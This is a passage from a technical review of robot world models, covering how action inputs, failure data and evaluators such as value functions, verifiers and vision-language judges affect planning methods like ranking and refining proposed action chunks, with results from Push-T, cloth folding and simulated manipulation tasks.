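*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turns Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, into a world model. It converts the policy's next 15 actions, about one second of movement, into poses (positions and orientations) of the robot's hand, and generates each frame using the pose for that moment. Only the small network that processes the actions is trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on DROID, a dataset of 95,599 robot-arm recordings from 564 scenes, took two to three days on 16 graphics processors.

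Removing the pose input made the predicted videos less like the real ones. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a drop of 3 decibels means roughly twice the squared pixel error, fell from 23.6 to 21.2 decibels for the fixed cameras and from 19.2 to 15.7 for the camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so a small error in the hand's pose shifts the whole picture.

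*ViewDreamer* (2026) supplies the poses as pictures. For each camera, the software draws the hand's pose as it would appear from that camera, and the network receives the drawing with the image. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model also given a task description may generate what the description implies instead of what the actions would cause. Tu, Wang and colleagues now give their model the same neutral sentence with every robot clip.

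One camera is seldom enough, because the arm often hides the object it is handling. Guo and colleagues report that models with a single view may show an object jumping into the gripper without contact. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a simple way to add views to the Veo 2 video generator. The researchers tile the pictures from four cameras (one above, one at the side and one on each wrist) into a single image and fine-tune the model to generate the whole tiled image. Guo and colleagues also predict their three views jointly. When they predicted the views separately, PSNR for the wrist camera fell to 15.9 decibels, almost as low as without the poses.

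### What demonstrations leave out

Expert demonstrations almost never show different actions in the same situation, so they may not reveal how the action affects the result. Let *s* be the block's distance from the target in centimetres, and suppose a push *a* changes it to *s*′ = *s* + *a*. If the expert always closes half the gap, then *a* = −0.5*s*, and every recording shows *s*′ = 0.5*s*. A model that ignores the action and always predicts *s*′ = 0.5*s* fits these recordings perfectly. Now suppose the block is 10 centimetres away and the planner evaluates pushing it 5 centimetres away from the target. The block would end up 15 centimetres away, but the model predicts 5.

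The same holds for the linear rule *s*′ = *As* + *Ba*. If the expert always acts by *a* = −*Ks*, the demonstrations determine only *A* − *BK*. A model that replaces *A* with *A* + *DK* and *B* with *B* + *D* fits them equally well, for any matrix *D* of the right size. If the recordings also contain random movements *e*, so that *a* = −*Ks* + *e*, the wrong model makes an error of *De* and training can correct it. Control engineers call the requirement for such variation sufficient excitation.

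Human operators are less consistent than this expert, so real models learn something about actions. But in successful demonstrations, the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes on it. A model trained on these demonstrations may predict a lift even when the gripper closes a centimetre to one side of the object. Yin and colleagues found that false successes of this kind were the most common error in their comparison models, which they trained on data collected by people.

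*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained world models on simulated grasps, many of them deliberately spoiled, and compared each model with a baseline that repeats the first frame. The best model's error in predicting how the objects moved was 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models had higher errors than the baseline. The arm was easier to predict because the models received its recorded poses as input. For example, Cosmos3 Nano's error was 38% lower than the baseline's for the gripper but only 3% lower for the objects.

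The lack of failures in the training data explains only part of this result. Further training on simulated grasps reduced Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 21% on failure clips, but by 37% on the other clips, which included successful holding. The model was evidently weak on these scenes whatever the outcome, perhaps because they looked unfamiliar. Tu and colleagues tested existing models on real videos and found that they predicted 100 failed runs less accurately than 100 successful ones. The gap, measured by PSNR, was smallest for Guo and colleagues' model. This may be because its training data, DROID, includes about 19,000 failed attempts, but the tested models also differ in many other ways.

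### Adding exploration and failures

The easiest remedy is to record random movement. For simulated Push-T, Qi and colleagues added 3,000 recordings of random disturbances to 500 expert demonstrations. On the real robot, they added five videos of random play, each several minutes long, to 100 demonstrations per task. In the simulated task, planning with the resulting world model scored about 10% higher than planning with a model trained without the random recordings. This method suits pushing because a tip that moves at random will often hit the block. A gripper that moves at random will rarely pick anything up, so the recordings will contain few examples of objects being lifted or dropped.

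Yin and colleagues had a robot play with objects more purposefully. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as stacking one object on another, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) tried to carry them out. The proposals deliberately varied the verbs and object names, because odd wording makes the VLA behave less predictably. The robot ran for up to eight hours without supervision. Software limits prevented drastic joint movements, and when an object drifted towards the edge of the arm's reach, the next instruction was to bring it back.

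They then fine-tuned the same world model on different recordings and tested it on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. The table gives the perceptual difference between predicted and real video (lower is better).

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slip | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
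| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

With the same number of hours of training data, robot play made little difference to the prediction error on successful clips but reduced it by about 18% on missed grasps. Variety alone does not explain this, because people playing freely with the objects also produced varied data, and the model trained on that data gave blurry predictions and was the worst at estimating how well policies would perform. Yin and colleagues suggest that human play differs too much from what robot policies do.

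Engineers can also produce failures deliberately. Zhao and colleagues took successful grasps in a simulator and shifted the hand, rotated it or changed when the gripper closed. They produced about 62,000 recordings, about 13,600 of which involve failures. They then trained Cosmos3 Nano on a selection in which nearly half the clips came from failed attempts, giving extra weight to the small image regions where contact happens. The model's object error fell by 28% overall and by 35% for objects absent from this training. Its error in predicting how the results of two different actions diverge, which is the most relevant measure for planning, fell by 43%.

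The gain on real failure videos was smaller, at 0.68 decibels of PSNR, and the method did not help every model. After the same training, DreamDojo, another of the five models, predicted the gripper better, but its object error rose by 21%. Adding clips in which the gripper closed without securing the object reduced the error on such contacts by 18%, but clips of successful holding remained the best training data for predicting that a grasped object stays in the gripper.

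Recordings of failed attempts don't need to be labeled as failures. *WorldLine* (2026) mixes missed grasps, slips and collisions into the training data as ordinary pairs of actions and video. Where the failures come from matters more than whether they are labeled. *WorldGuide* (2026) produces coarse mistakes, such as knocked-over objects, by disturbing a simulator. It produces near misses by running half-trained versions of the policy, which fail at the decisive moments, for example by letting go too early.

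Tu and colleagues try to avoid using failure videos. They alter the actions of successful recordings, have the world model generate several possible results, and reward those that follow the altered actions and that a vision-language model rates as physically plausible. This raised average PSNR only from 25.8 to 26.1 decibels. When they rewarded plausibility alone, the world model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved. The vision-language model can reject a video in which the block passes through the gripper, but if a slip and a firm grasp both look plausible, it cannot determine which would have happened.

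## How an evaluator scores an action or an outcome

The software needs a score from the evaluator to choose between two predicted results. The four common kinds of evaluator need different training labels.

| Evaluator | What it estimates | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | How good a single state is | A measured score for each state |
| Value function | How much success will follow from a state | Recorded runs and their outcomes |
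| Failure classifier | Whether a state is unacceptable | Examples of acceptable and unacceptable states |
| Vision-language judge | Whether images match a task description | None for the task, but human labels to check its answers |

Reward predictors, value functions and failure classifiers can score the same state differently. Suppose a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf has a firm grip on the cup but is still far from the shelf. A reward predictor that measures distance to the shelf gives this state a low score, while a value function gives it a high one because a firm grip usually leads to success. If the arm is carrying the cup over an open laptop, a failure classifier may flag the state even though the robot will probably finish the task. Safety filters use such classifiers to decide when to override an action.

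### Rewards for pushing and folding

The Push-T simulator gives the block's exact position and angle. Qi and colleagues compute the reward from the distance between the block's corners in the predicted state and the same corners at the target. Turning the block moves its corners, so this distance reflects errors in both position and angle.

When the input is camera images, a small network has to estimate this distance. To train it for the real table, Qi and colleagues took the true positions from printed markers. The robot doesn't need the markers while it runs, because the network uses only the images.

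One progress reward for folding clothes starts at 0 for a garment spread flat and rises with each successful grasp and move. If a fold takes four moves, the reward is 0.5 after two. These labels are easy to produce, but they come from expert demonstrations, which contain few botched folds. The labels don't determine the score of a bunched-up sleeve, so the network could score it like a folded one.

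A reward predictor also doesn't account for what happens after the state it scores. If the arm is on the wrong side of the block, it should first move round to the other side. That doesn't move the block, so a reward based on the block's distance from its goal scores the move no higher than standing still. A small nudge from the wrong side may score higher because it brings the block a few millimetres closer to the goal.

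### Discounting a final success

A value function estimates what will follow later. Many robot tasks have a sparse reward, which means that the robot receives a reward only at the end of a run. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), which adapts a video model from NVIDIA to robot control, defines the value of a state *s* at step *t* as:

*V*(*s*) = E[γᴴ⁻ᵗ *R* | *s*ₜ = *s*]

Here *R* is the final reward, from 0 to 1, *H* is the last step, and E is the average over the runs that the policy would produce from *s*. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so an early success counts for more than a late one.

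The table shows two attempts to put a cup on a shelf, with γ = 0.9. The runs are identical until the gripper closes.

| Step | Successful run | Label | Failed run | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper above the cup | 0.66 | Gripper above the cup | 0 |
| 2 | Gripper beside the cup | 0.73 | Gripper beside the cup | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper closed on the middle | 0.81 | Gripper closed on the rim | 0 |
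| 4 | Cup in the air | 0.90 | Cup slipping | 0 |
| 5 | Cup on the shelf | 1.00 | Cup on the table | 0 |

The final reward of 1 becomes 0.9 one step earlier, 0.81 two steps earlier, and so on. At step 2 the network has one label of 0.73 and one of 0 for the same state, so training with squared error teaches it to predict the average, *V*(*s*) = 0.36.

The action-value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. At step 2, *Q* is 0.73 for gripping the middle and 0 for gripping the rim, so the software can compare the grips without a world model. If it uses *V* instead, it needs a world model to predict the state after each grip, and *V* scores those states 0.81 and 0.

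*V* also depends on the policy. If the policy improves and grips the middle nine times out of ten, *V* at step 2 rises from 0.36 to 0.66, even though the scene is the same. Engineers therefore have to update a value function when the policy changes. They also need failed runs in the data, because labels from the successful run alone would show how long the task takes but not what can go wrong.

*Cosmos Policy* tested both functions on a two-armed robot, using difficult starting positions for two tasks, putting candies in a bowl and putting candy in a zip bag. The training data included 648 recorded runs with their outcomes, of which 505 came from earlier tests of several policies. Planning with *V* and a world model raised the average score by 12.5 points over the policy alone and did better than planning with *Q*. The paper attributes the difference between *V* and *Q* to the difficulty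 of learning *Q* accurately from so few runs. This is plausible, since learning *Q* requires learning the effects of actions as well as their worth, but two tasks are a narrow basis for preferring *V* in general.

For each proposed action, the system predicts three futures and estimates the value of each one five times. It sorts the 15 estimates into predicted successes and predicted failures and averages only the larger group. This keeps a few outliers from distorting the score. But if eight estimates predict success and seven predict failure, the seven have no effect on the score, even though they may be a reason for caution.

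### Values from a company's own robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a value function to improve its policy during training. In *π\*0.6*, people label each run with its outcome and sometimes take control to correct the robot. The value function learns to predict the number of steps left until success, scaled so that 0 means finished and −1 means the maximum length of the task. It outputs a probability for each of 201 ranges of values, and the value is the average of this distribution.

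The training program then calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the robot did than the value function predicted. Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps, the robot works for 50 steps, and the value function then predicts 230. The robot has saved 20 steps, so the advantage is 300 − 50 − 230 = 20. If the second prediction is 290 because the robot has dropped the shirt, the advantage is −40.

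The policy trains on both good and bad actions, and an extra input labels each one. When the robot is working, engineers set this input to "good", so the value function doesn't have to run. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains also depend on the new data and the human corrections, so they don't measure the value function's accuracy.

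### Re-ranking the actions of a finished policy

A value function can also improve a policy without retraining it. Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, introduced Value-Guided Policy Steering (V-GPS). The policy proposes several actions, and a separate network estimates *Q* for each from the camera image and the instruction. The robot then carries out either the highest-scoring action or one drawn at random with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/β). A smaller β makes the top-scoring action more likely to be drawn.

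*Q* was trained on about 175,000 recordings from two datasets, with no labels of success or failure. The training treats every recording as a success and marks its last three steps as the moment of completion. The target for each step is its reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, so the estimates for earlier steps gradually come to reflect the success at the end.

No recording counts as a failure, so low scores come from the training method, calibrated Q-learning. It lowers the estimates for actions that the policy might take and raises those for recorded actions. It stops lowering an estimate once that estimate falls below the value of a reference policy. A low score may therefore mean only that an action differs from the demonstrations, not that a robot tried it and failed.

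Even so, re-ranking raised the average success rate of Octo, an open-source policy, from 24% to 44% on six real tasks. In one task, Octo often dropped a toy mushroom before reaching the target cloth. The value function gave higher scores to keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth, and success on that task rose from 35% to 70%. The gains in simulation were mostly smaller. OpenVLA, a much larger policy, improved from 24% to 27%, and a version of Octo got worse at putting a spoon on a towel. Nakamoto and colleagues expect re-ranking to be of limited help with unfamiliar objects and instructions.

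Later systems often call the scoring network a verifier. Two examples from 2025 are *RoboMonkey* and *RoVer*, both cited in *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026). The verifier in *VeriSpace* (2026) compares small geometric differences between actions and estimates whether each brings the task closer to completion. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), a vision-language model writes several wordings of the instruction before the robot starts, and the verifier also chooses among these.

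*E-TTS* (2026) trains its verifier on pairs of sampled actions and labels the one closer to the expert's action as better. This method needs no failed runs, but closeness to one expert's action is a poor measure of success when there are two good options. Suppose the robot can pass the obstacle on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1, and the recorded expert went left. The method then labels driving into the obstacle at 0 as better than passing safely on the right, because 0 is one unit from the expert's action and +1 is two units away.

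*DiVeR* (2026) concentrates its verifier's training on the states where the choice of action matters most. For example, small differences between actions matter little while the arm crosses empty space but can decide whether a grasp succeeds. The paper reports that its verifier runs more than 700 times faster than one built on a vision-language model and gives a 4.6% higher success rate. This speed lets the robot score more actions before the camera image is out of date.

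### How accurate vision-language judges are

Qi and colleagues used the vision-language model GPT-4o as the evaluator. They gave it the last predicted image for each of ten proposed actions and asked which best met the goal. This method avoids defining a numerical reward, but it relies on at least one of the ten actions being acceptable.

Some researchers ask a vision-language model whether a run succeeded, and its answers can be compared with known outcomes. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested GPT-4o on recorded videos. It recognised 95% of the successes in a simulated benchmark and 81% of those on a real robot. They report that it rarely mistook a failure for a success.

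Scardecchia and Yang found the opposite pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They tested it on 48 recordings of real robots, half labelled by humans as successes and half as failures, and took the majority of its three answers for each. It agreed with the human labels on 42, recognising all 24 successes but accepting 6 of the 24 failures as successes. The tests used different tasks and prompts, so they can't show which model is the better judge.

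Even with an overall accuracy of 88%, these errors can greatly inflate a policy's measured success rate. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 runs, a judge that accepts every success and a quarter of the failures would report about 32 successes, most of them false. The figure of a quarter is a rough estimate from 24 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 47%.

On some tasks, Scardecchia and Yang let the judge answer 0.5 when the robot completed only part of the job. An average of 50% could then mean that half the runs succeeded or that every run was only partly completed. The human labels in their accuracy check were only success or failure, so the 42 out of 48 result doesn't measure how well the judge recognises partial success.

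Occlusion also makes judging harder, because the robot's hand can hide an object. When Scardecchia and Yang used the judge to score generated runs, they gave it the starting image and the images after 20 and 40 steps. If the hand hides the cup in the last image, the judge can only infer from the earlier ones whether the cup is still in the gripper. Neither accuracy test gives a separate figure for such cases.

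Both tests also used recorded video, while an evaluator inside a planner sees generated images. If the world model shows a cup in the gripper when the real cup would have slipped, the evaluator can describe the image correctly and still misjudge the real outcome. When Quevedo and colleagues added noise to a policy's actions, its success rate was 50% in generated video and 9% in the simulator. They attribute the gap to the world model, which is likely, but the evaluator could have contributed if it was less accurate on generated images.

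### A correct prediction with the wrong score

Even with a perfect world model, the robot can choose the wrong action if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. Suppose the evaluator in Push-T measures only the distance from the block's centre to the target's centre. Push A would leave the centres 1 centimetre apart but the block turned 180 degrees from the correct angle. Push B would leave them 3 centimetres apart with the block at the correct angle. The evaluator scores A higher, so the robot makes the wrong push. More training data for the world model would not help, because it already predicts both results exactly.

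Measuring each corner's distance from its target position fixes this. After push A, a corner 5 centimetres from the block's centre would be 9 to 11 centimetres away. After push B, every corner would be 3 centimetres away, so the evaluator would choose B.

Now suppose the evaluator measures the corners correctly, but the world model wrongly predicts that push A leaves the block at the right angle. The predicted corners are then only 1 centimetre from their targets, so the robot again chooses A. The cause this time is a prediction error rather than a scoring error.

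Engineers can separate prediction error from scoring error by carrying out the push and recording the result. They compare the predicted image with the recorded one to find the prediction error. To find the scoring error, they run the evaluator on the recorded image and compare its score with a measurement of the block that doesn't depend on the evaluator, such as one from printed markers or a human label.

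## Choosing among proposed actions by predicting their results

Qi and colleagues call their combination of policy, world model and evaluator generative predictive control (GPC). They train a diffusion policy on demonstrations and then freeze its weights, so planning affects only which action chunk the robot executes. Engineers can therefore add the planner to a finished policy, and they can train the policy and the world model on different data.

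### Ranking and refining

GPC can plan by ranking or by refining. Ranking repeats four steps:

1. The policy starts from *K* different noise samples and generates *K* chunks *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, which are called proposals.
2. The world model predicts the observations *W*(*I*, *a*ₖ) that would follow each proposal, where *I* is the current observation.
3. The evaluator *R* scores each prediction.
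4. The robot executes the first part of the proposal with the highest score, then takes new images.

The formula for the chosen proposal is:

*k*\* = arg maxₖ *R*(*W*(*I*, *a*ₖ))

Here arg max means the value of *k* that gives the highest score. Like the action-value function *Q*, *R*(*W*(*I*, *a*)) takes a situation and an action and returns a score. But it consists of two networks, and the world model *W* can learn from random play that nobody has scored.

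Refining starts from a single proposal *a*⁽⁰⁾ and changes it in *M* small steps:

*a*⁽ᵐ⁾ = *a*⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ + η⁽ᵐ⁾ ∇ₐ*R*(*W*(*I*, *a*⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾))

The gradient ∇ₐ*R* measures how much the predicted score changes when each number in the chunk changes slightly. The software computes it by working backwards through the evaluator and the world model. The step size η sets how far the chunk moves in the direction that raises the score.

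Suppose the block is 10 centimetres from the target and the tip slips a little, so a push of *a* centimetres moves the block by 0.8*a*. If the score is −(10 − 0.8*a*)², the best push is 12.5 centimetres. Ranking proposals of 9, 10 and 11 centimetres selects 11, which leaves the block 1.2 centimetres short. Refining can reach a push that the policy did not propose. Starting from 10 with a step size of 0.5, it moves to 11.6 and then to 12.2 centimetres, which leaves the block less than 0.3 centimetres short.

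However, refining only finds improvements close to where it starts. If the tip misses the block, slightly changing the chunk still leaves the block in place, so the gradient is zero and the chunk doesn't change. If the planned path passes an obstacle on the left, refining can't gradually move it to the right without the path crossing the obstacle. Qi and colleagues therefore rely on the policy for a good starting point.

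Refining also needs an evaluator with a usable gradient, while ranking only needs one that can choose among the results, so it also works with a vision-language model as judge. The two methods can be combined by refining each of *K* proposals for *M* steps and then ranking the refined chunks. This takes about *K* × *M* runs of the world model.

### How many proposals are enough

If 30% of the policy's proposals are good, the chance that five independent proposals are all bad is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With perfect selection, the robot therefore executes a good chunk 83% of the time instead of 30%. In general, if a share *p* of proposals is good, the chance that at least one of *K* independent proposals is good is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

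| Share of good proposals | 1 proposal | 5 proposals | 50 proposals | 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures hold only if the share of good proposals is the same in every situation, which is unlikely. Suppose 60% of the proposals are good in half of the situations and none are good in the other half. The average is still 30%, but five proposals include a good one only 49% of the time. More proposals would barely help, because nearly all the failures occur in situations where the policy proposes no good actions.

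The proposals may also be too similar, and a planner gains little by comparing 50 nearly identical pushes. Pan and colleagues found that the actions drawn from a flow policy formed a single cluster even at moments that seemed ambiguous. Drawing proposals from several versions of the policy can add variety. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) uses five checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in one training run.

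Proposing more actions can make selection worse, because a larger pool contains more bad actions that the world model happens to overrate. In an experiment in *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026), the 20 best-scored candidates included a feasible action sequence in 97% of cases when there were 72 candidates, but in less than 66% when there were 288.

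### Push-T scores and decision times

In the simulated Push-T task with exact block positions, using the learned model to rank 5,000 proposals raised the average overlap from the policy's 0.812 to 0.934, compared with 0.952 when using the true simulator. The learned model's errors seem to have reduced the overlap by only about 0.02. Even with the true simulator, the average overlap was below the maximum of 1, so a better world model alone would not solve the task completely.

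With camera images, scores were lower and planning was much slower. The table gives averages over 100 simulated runs.

| Method | Proposals | Gradient steps | Overlap | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1 | 0 | 0.642 | 0.46 |
| Ranking | 50 | 0 | 0.698 | 5.8 |
| Ranking | 100 | 0 | 0.739 | 11.7 |
| Refining | 1 | 25 | 0.791 | 39.1 |
| Both | 10 | 25 | 0.882 | 374.1 |

Ranking time grew almost in proportion to the number of proposals, at about 0.11 seconds each. In principle, a computer with enough parallel capacity could predict all the results at once, since no prediction depends on another. The gradient steps in refining must run one after another, at about 1.5 seconds each, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

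Refining one proposal scored higher than ranking 100 proposals, but it took 39 seconds, more than three times as long. Ranking could have evaluated about 340 proposals in that time. The comparison stops at 100, so it doesn't show which method performs better with the same computing time.

The simulation pauses while the planner computes, so slow planning doesn't lower the score, but it would matter on a real robot. At 10 commands per second, the nine actions that the robot executes from each chunk last 0.9 seconds, so one minute of movement requires about 67 decisions. Computing them would take 13 minutes with 100 ranked proposals and nearly seven hours with the combined method, which has the best score in the table but would hardly be usable on a physical robot.

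Qi and colleagues also compared ranking with other ways of improving a policy on four simulated image tasks: Push-T, drawing a triangle, stacking blocks and swapping a cube with a sphere. The alternatives included V-GPS, which scores actions directly with *Q*, without a world model. All the methods started from the same diffusion policy, and the alternatives compared 100 candidates per decision. The best version of ranking scored highest overall. This is some evidence that predicting an action's outcome adds information that scoring the action directly misses, at least when the evaluator has little training data.

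### What ten real trials can show

On the physical robot, Qi and colleagues tested Push-T and clothes folding with 10 trials per task. They ranked only 10 proposals, and each decision took about 3 seconds. They tried refining on Push-T only.

Ten trials can show that the system runs on real hardware and can finish the task, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it will. If 8 of the 10 trials succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 44% to 97%. Comparisons between methods are even less certain. If the policy alone succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, the planner would have to succeed in all 10 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test.

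In another experiment, the T block shared the table with an R-shaped block, a combination absent from the training data. Both planning methods succeeded from all three starting positions, while the policy alone failed from one. This is consistent with planning helping in unfamiliar situations, but the difference is a single run. The simulated tests are much better evidence that planning improves on the policy, although they omit most of the difficulties of a real table.

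### Making decisions faster

Predicting images takes up most of GPC's running time, and a world model that generates each image in one pass saves much of that time. *DriftWorld* (2026) uses such a model to rank 50 proposals and reports better Push-T scores than with the GPC world model, in much less time. Ranking 50 proposals has also become a way to compare world models. *Target-Consistent Action Guidance via Semi-Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Drifting World Models* (2026) ranks 50 proposals with its own model and reports overlaps of 0.744 and 0.740 for two policies, close to what Qi and colleagues achieved with 100 proposals.

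Once predictions are fast, other steps take most of the computing time. In tests reported in *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models* (2026), generating extra proposals for ranking took 19.4 milliseconds, while predicting their results took only 3.6. Refining with 24 gradient steps took more than 400 milliseconds.

The paper's own method adds 4.2 milliseconds to each control step. Its world model is affine in the action, so it predicts the result as a fixed term plus a matrix multiplied by the action. With a suitable quadratic score, finding the best action is then a convex problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one. A standard solver can find it without running the neural network again. This makes planning fast, but the effect of a push is affine only over a limited range. For example, moving the tip 2 centimetres further may push the block further,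 or it may make the tip slide off the edge.

### Searching without the policy

Qi and colleagues also removed the policy and had the planner search for actions directly. They tried the cross-entropy method (CEM), model predictive path integral control (MPPI), and gradient ascent without a proposal to start from. CEM, which Finn and Levine's robot used, repeatedly samples around the best candidates. MPPI averages the samples, giving more weight to those that score well. All three methods had success rates below 0.2 on Push-T with images.

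One reason is the number of possible chunks. A Push-T chunk contains 16 moves. Even if a chunk worked whenever every move was within 90 degrees of the correct direction, only one random chunk in 65,536 would work. A policy trained on demonstrations generates smooth movements that approach the block, so a much larger share of its proposals is worth testing.

Even with a perfect world model, a planner can fail to find good actions. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026) tested planners in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which the planners also used to predict results. With only eight candidates per decision, a planner that used learned proposals succeeded in most trials, while CEM failed in all of them. The predictions were exact, so the failures must have come from the search. Extensive search in the simulator also worked, and it is practical when each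 prediction takes little compute.

### Diffusion model predictive control

Before GPC, *Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) combined a diffusion policy with a diffusion world model in a planner called D-MPC. Like GPC, D-MPC samples action sequences, predicts their results and picks the best. It works from joint angles, positions and similar numbers instead of images. Its evaluator adds the predicted rewards along the sequence to the value of the final state, so a sequence that prepares for a later success can score well.

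The main difference between GPC and D-MPC is that GPC's world model predicts one step and feeds the result back in, while D-MPC's generates the whole sequence of future states together. On six datasets of simulated walking and hopping, D-MPC scored 66.0 on average, where 100 represents an expert. Replacing its world model with a diffusion model that predicts one step at a time lowered the score to 57.8. Zhou and colleagues also measured prediction error and found that it grew more slowly when the model generated the whole sequence.

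On the same datasets, behaviour cloning scored 41.9 and implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method without a world model, scored 67.5. Planning made up for mediocre demonstrations but didn't beat the best alternative. Its advantage is that its goal can be changed without retraining. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a formula that rewarded a chosen body height, the simulated walker lunged, balanced or jumped depending on the height.

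"Diffusion Model Predictive Control" also describes a faster alternative to the planner, a small network trained to reproduce the actions that D-MPC chose for the states in the datasets. This network scored 65.1, almost as high as the planner, and ran as fast as an ordinary policy. However, it learned the planner's choices for only one task, so changing the goal means recording new choices and training again.

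### Planning in latent codes

Predicting a latent code instead of an image also saves computation. *When to Refine* (2026) reviews latent planners, some of which score actions as RoboJEPA does, by how close the final predicted code is to the code of a goal image. One of these, LeWorldModel, has only about 15 million parameters. This scoring needs no separate evaluator, but it does need a goal image, and a smaller distance between codes may not mean more progress on the task.

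*DREAMSTEER* (2026) ranks the proposals of a frozen vision-language-action model (VLA). Its world model predicts the result of each proposal in latent codes and decodes it into images, which a vision-language model trained as a value function then scores. The scores only need to put the candidates for the same moment in the right order, so ranking can tolerate some errors that affect all proposals alike, such as every score being 0.2 too high. GPC's world model sometimes predicted images in which letter-shaped blocks overlapped, which is physically impossible, but Qi and colleagues found that planning with its predictions still improved on the policy.

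*DREAM-Chunk* (2026) uses latent predictions to react during a chunk. The policy proposes several chunks, and the world model predicts the codes each would lead to. As the robot moves, the software compares the actual code with the predicted ones and follows the chunk that best fits the current state. If the block slips to the left, the robot can switch to a chunk predicted to pass through a similar state. The method needs no evaluator, but it can only select corrections already among the proposals.

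### Searching over the policy's noise

A planner can also search over the random numbers from which the policy generates its actions. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow-matching policy whose sampler adds no fresh noise, so each starting noise ε leads to exactly one action chunk *a* = *g*(ε; *z*), where *z* is the latent code of the situation. The planner changes the movement by adjusting ε.

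A plan consists of five noise vectors, one for each of five successive chunks. For chunk *h*, the software computes:

*a*ₕ = *g*(εₕ; *z*ₕ₋₁)

*z*ₕ = *f*(*z*ₕ₋₁, *a*ₕ)

Here *f* is the world model, and *z*₀ comes from the current images. Each chunk therefore fits the situation the world model predicts after the previous one. A plan's score is the distance between *z*₅ and the code of a goal image. The planner tests 64 plans and samples again around the best, for three rounds in total. It then executes the first chunk of the best plan.

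A random Gaussian noise vector of *A* numbers has a length close to √*A* when *A* is large. Repeatedly averaging the noise vectors of good plans produces much shorter vectors, which were rare in the policy's training. The planner therefore rescales every vector to length √*A* before the policy uses it. In the obstacle example, positive noise leads to the right and negative noise to the left. If both score well, their average is close to 0, where a learned policy may steer into the obstacle. Here *A* is 1, so rescaling leaves only the values −1 and +1, both of which are safe.

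The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and placing a square nut on a peg. Hegde and colleagues ran five trained copies of the network 50 times each.

| Task | Policy alone | Noise planning | Without stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 94.0% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Can | 82.8% | 78.8% | 23.0% |
| Square | 80.4% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

Noise planning helped on two tasks and scored 4 points below the policy on Can. The copies differed from one another by about that much, so the drop may be due to chance. Noise planning raised the average success rate across all six tasks in the study, but the gains on these three are small for the computation required. Generating a chunk takes eight runs of the network and predicting its result takes one more, so the 192 plans in a decision require 8,640 runs, although many can happen in parallel. Hegde and colleagues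 acknowledge that planning is slow and needs a goal. In their experiments, the goal came from a demonstration, 25 steps after the moment most similar to the current one, so the planner had guidance that the policy did not.

When the planner searched over actions directly, success fell to between 3% and 8% for every world model Hegde and colleagues tested. They conclude that the planner exploited errors in the models. Those errors probably contributed, but searching with too few samples could have had much the same effect. For the three tasks in the table, five action chunks contain 175 numbers, and 192 samples cover very little of that space. CEM also failed with few candidates in MuJoCo, where there were no model errors to exploit. Testing the same planner with the true simulator would separate the two causes.

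### Why the policy helps and what it limits

The policy makes the search smaller and keeps the candidates close to actions in the world model's training data. In Push-T, the recordings contain many pushes near the edge of the block and probably none in which the tip swings wildly across the table. The model's prediction for a wild swing is therefore mostly unreliable, and so is a high score based on it. If all candidates come from the policy, the planner rarely relies on such predictions.

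Ranking can only choose among the actions the policy proposes, so it helps when at least one of them is good. For example, if the arm has just missed a grasp and most proposals repeat the failed movement, ranking may find one that approaches from a little further left. But if the arm is reaching for a beater that stands outside the range of positions in the demonstrations, every proposal may reach for the wrong place, and the planner can only choose the least bad one. Generating more proposals also can't produce commands outside the demonstrated range, because the policy's commands are clipped to that range.

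Some planners search beyond the actions a policy proposes. *PILOT* (2026) uses a VLA's action only as the starting point for CEM, so the search can move away from it when the world model predicts a better result. Even a policy that is unreliable on its own can therefore be useful. *FlowMPC* (2026) adjusts a flow-matching policy's actions with MPPI and succeeded more often than the policy alone on both tasks tested. But the further the search moves from the policy's actions, the more it relies on the world model to predict the results of unfamiliar actions correctly, so random movement in the model's training data becomes more important.

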